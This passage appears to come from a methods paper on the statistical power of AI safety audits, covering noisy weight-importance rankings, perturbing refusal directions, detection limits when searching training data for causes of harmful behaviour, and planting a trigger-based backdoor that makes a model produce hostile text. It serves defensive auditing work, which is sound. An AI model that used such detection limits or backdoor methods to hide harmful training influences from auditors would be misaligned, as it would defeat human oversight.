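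Ranking individual weights can also select some that score highly only by chance. Suppose all weights are equally important, and a researcher estimates each one's Fisher score from 100 prompts with normally distributed gradients. By chance, 1% of the weights would appear at least 36% more important than average. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 70 million weights. Rescoring the top-ranked weights on a second set of prompts would show how many keep their high scores.

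The more direct test is to perturb the weights along the flagged directions and along an equal number of other directions by the same amount, then compare how many refusals each change removes. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 50 safety examples repaired the damage from fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Such a repair supports the claim about particular directions only if it works less well along other directions.

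### When a study finds nothing

Sketch noise and shrinkage both make real influence harder to find. Suppose an auditor searches a million training examples for any that caused a model's harmful behaviour, and none scores higher than chance could produce. How reassuring this is depends on the smallest influence the search could have detected.

The table gives the smallest true score that such a search would detect 80% of the time, while allowing a 5% chance of at least one false positive. These figures are for the case where the query and the training examples each have a damped self-influence of 100 and the projection noise is at its first-order limit for unrelated examples.

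| Sketch size m | Projection noise | Detectable score, one example chosen in advance | Detectable score, search of a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 19.3 |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| 16,384 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

At m = 4,096, an example with a true score of 5 would pass the threshold only about 2% of the time. Shrinkage makes such examples even harder to detect. If projection halved the scores and left the noise unchanged, the smallest detectable score in the search would rise from 9.6 to about 19.

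Many small influences can also add up. The search would miss almost all of a thousand examples with true scores of 5, but their scores sum to 5,000. The standard deviation of the error in that sum would be only about 50 if the errors were independent, and about 1,600, less than a third of the total, if they were perfectly correlated. An auditor who suspects a particular source should therefore score it as a group, chosen before looking at the individual scores.

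A report on the search at m = 4,096 could then make a much narrower claim than "no training example caused the behaviour": "We found no single example above the threshold. The search had an 80% chance of detecting a score of 9.6, before allowing for shrinkage."

Null results from retraining need the same information. Paulo and colleagues found that misalignment did not change significantly after they removed the examples that WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, rated most harmful. If the misalignment rate had a standard deviation of 3 points across training runs, a comparison of two sets of 12 runs would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3.4 points, but could easily miss a change of 2 points.

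Sule and colleagues found that curvature does not predict how often a diffusion model copies an image, but this result is similarly hard to interpret without a detection limit. They generated 10,000 images per model. If a model had 128 training images and every output was a copy, each training image would appear about 78 times on average, with a random variation of 11%. If the true copying rates varied by 10% and half the variance in the curvature estimates was noise, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.23. This is slightly below the 0.25 that a sample of 128 images can detect 80% of the time. The real noise may be much lower and the conclusion may be correct, but the published result does not rule out a moderate relationship.

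Auditors can measure the detection limit directly by planting examples in the training data. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a prompt contained a trigger, then used their method to search for the training examples responsible, with an average precision of about 0.95. But an obvious trigger is easy to find, so an auditor who wants to rule out subtle influences needs to plant examples with equally subtle effects.
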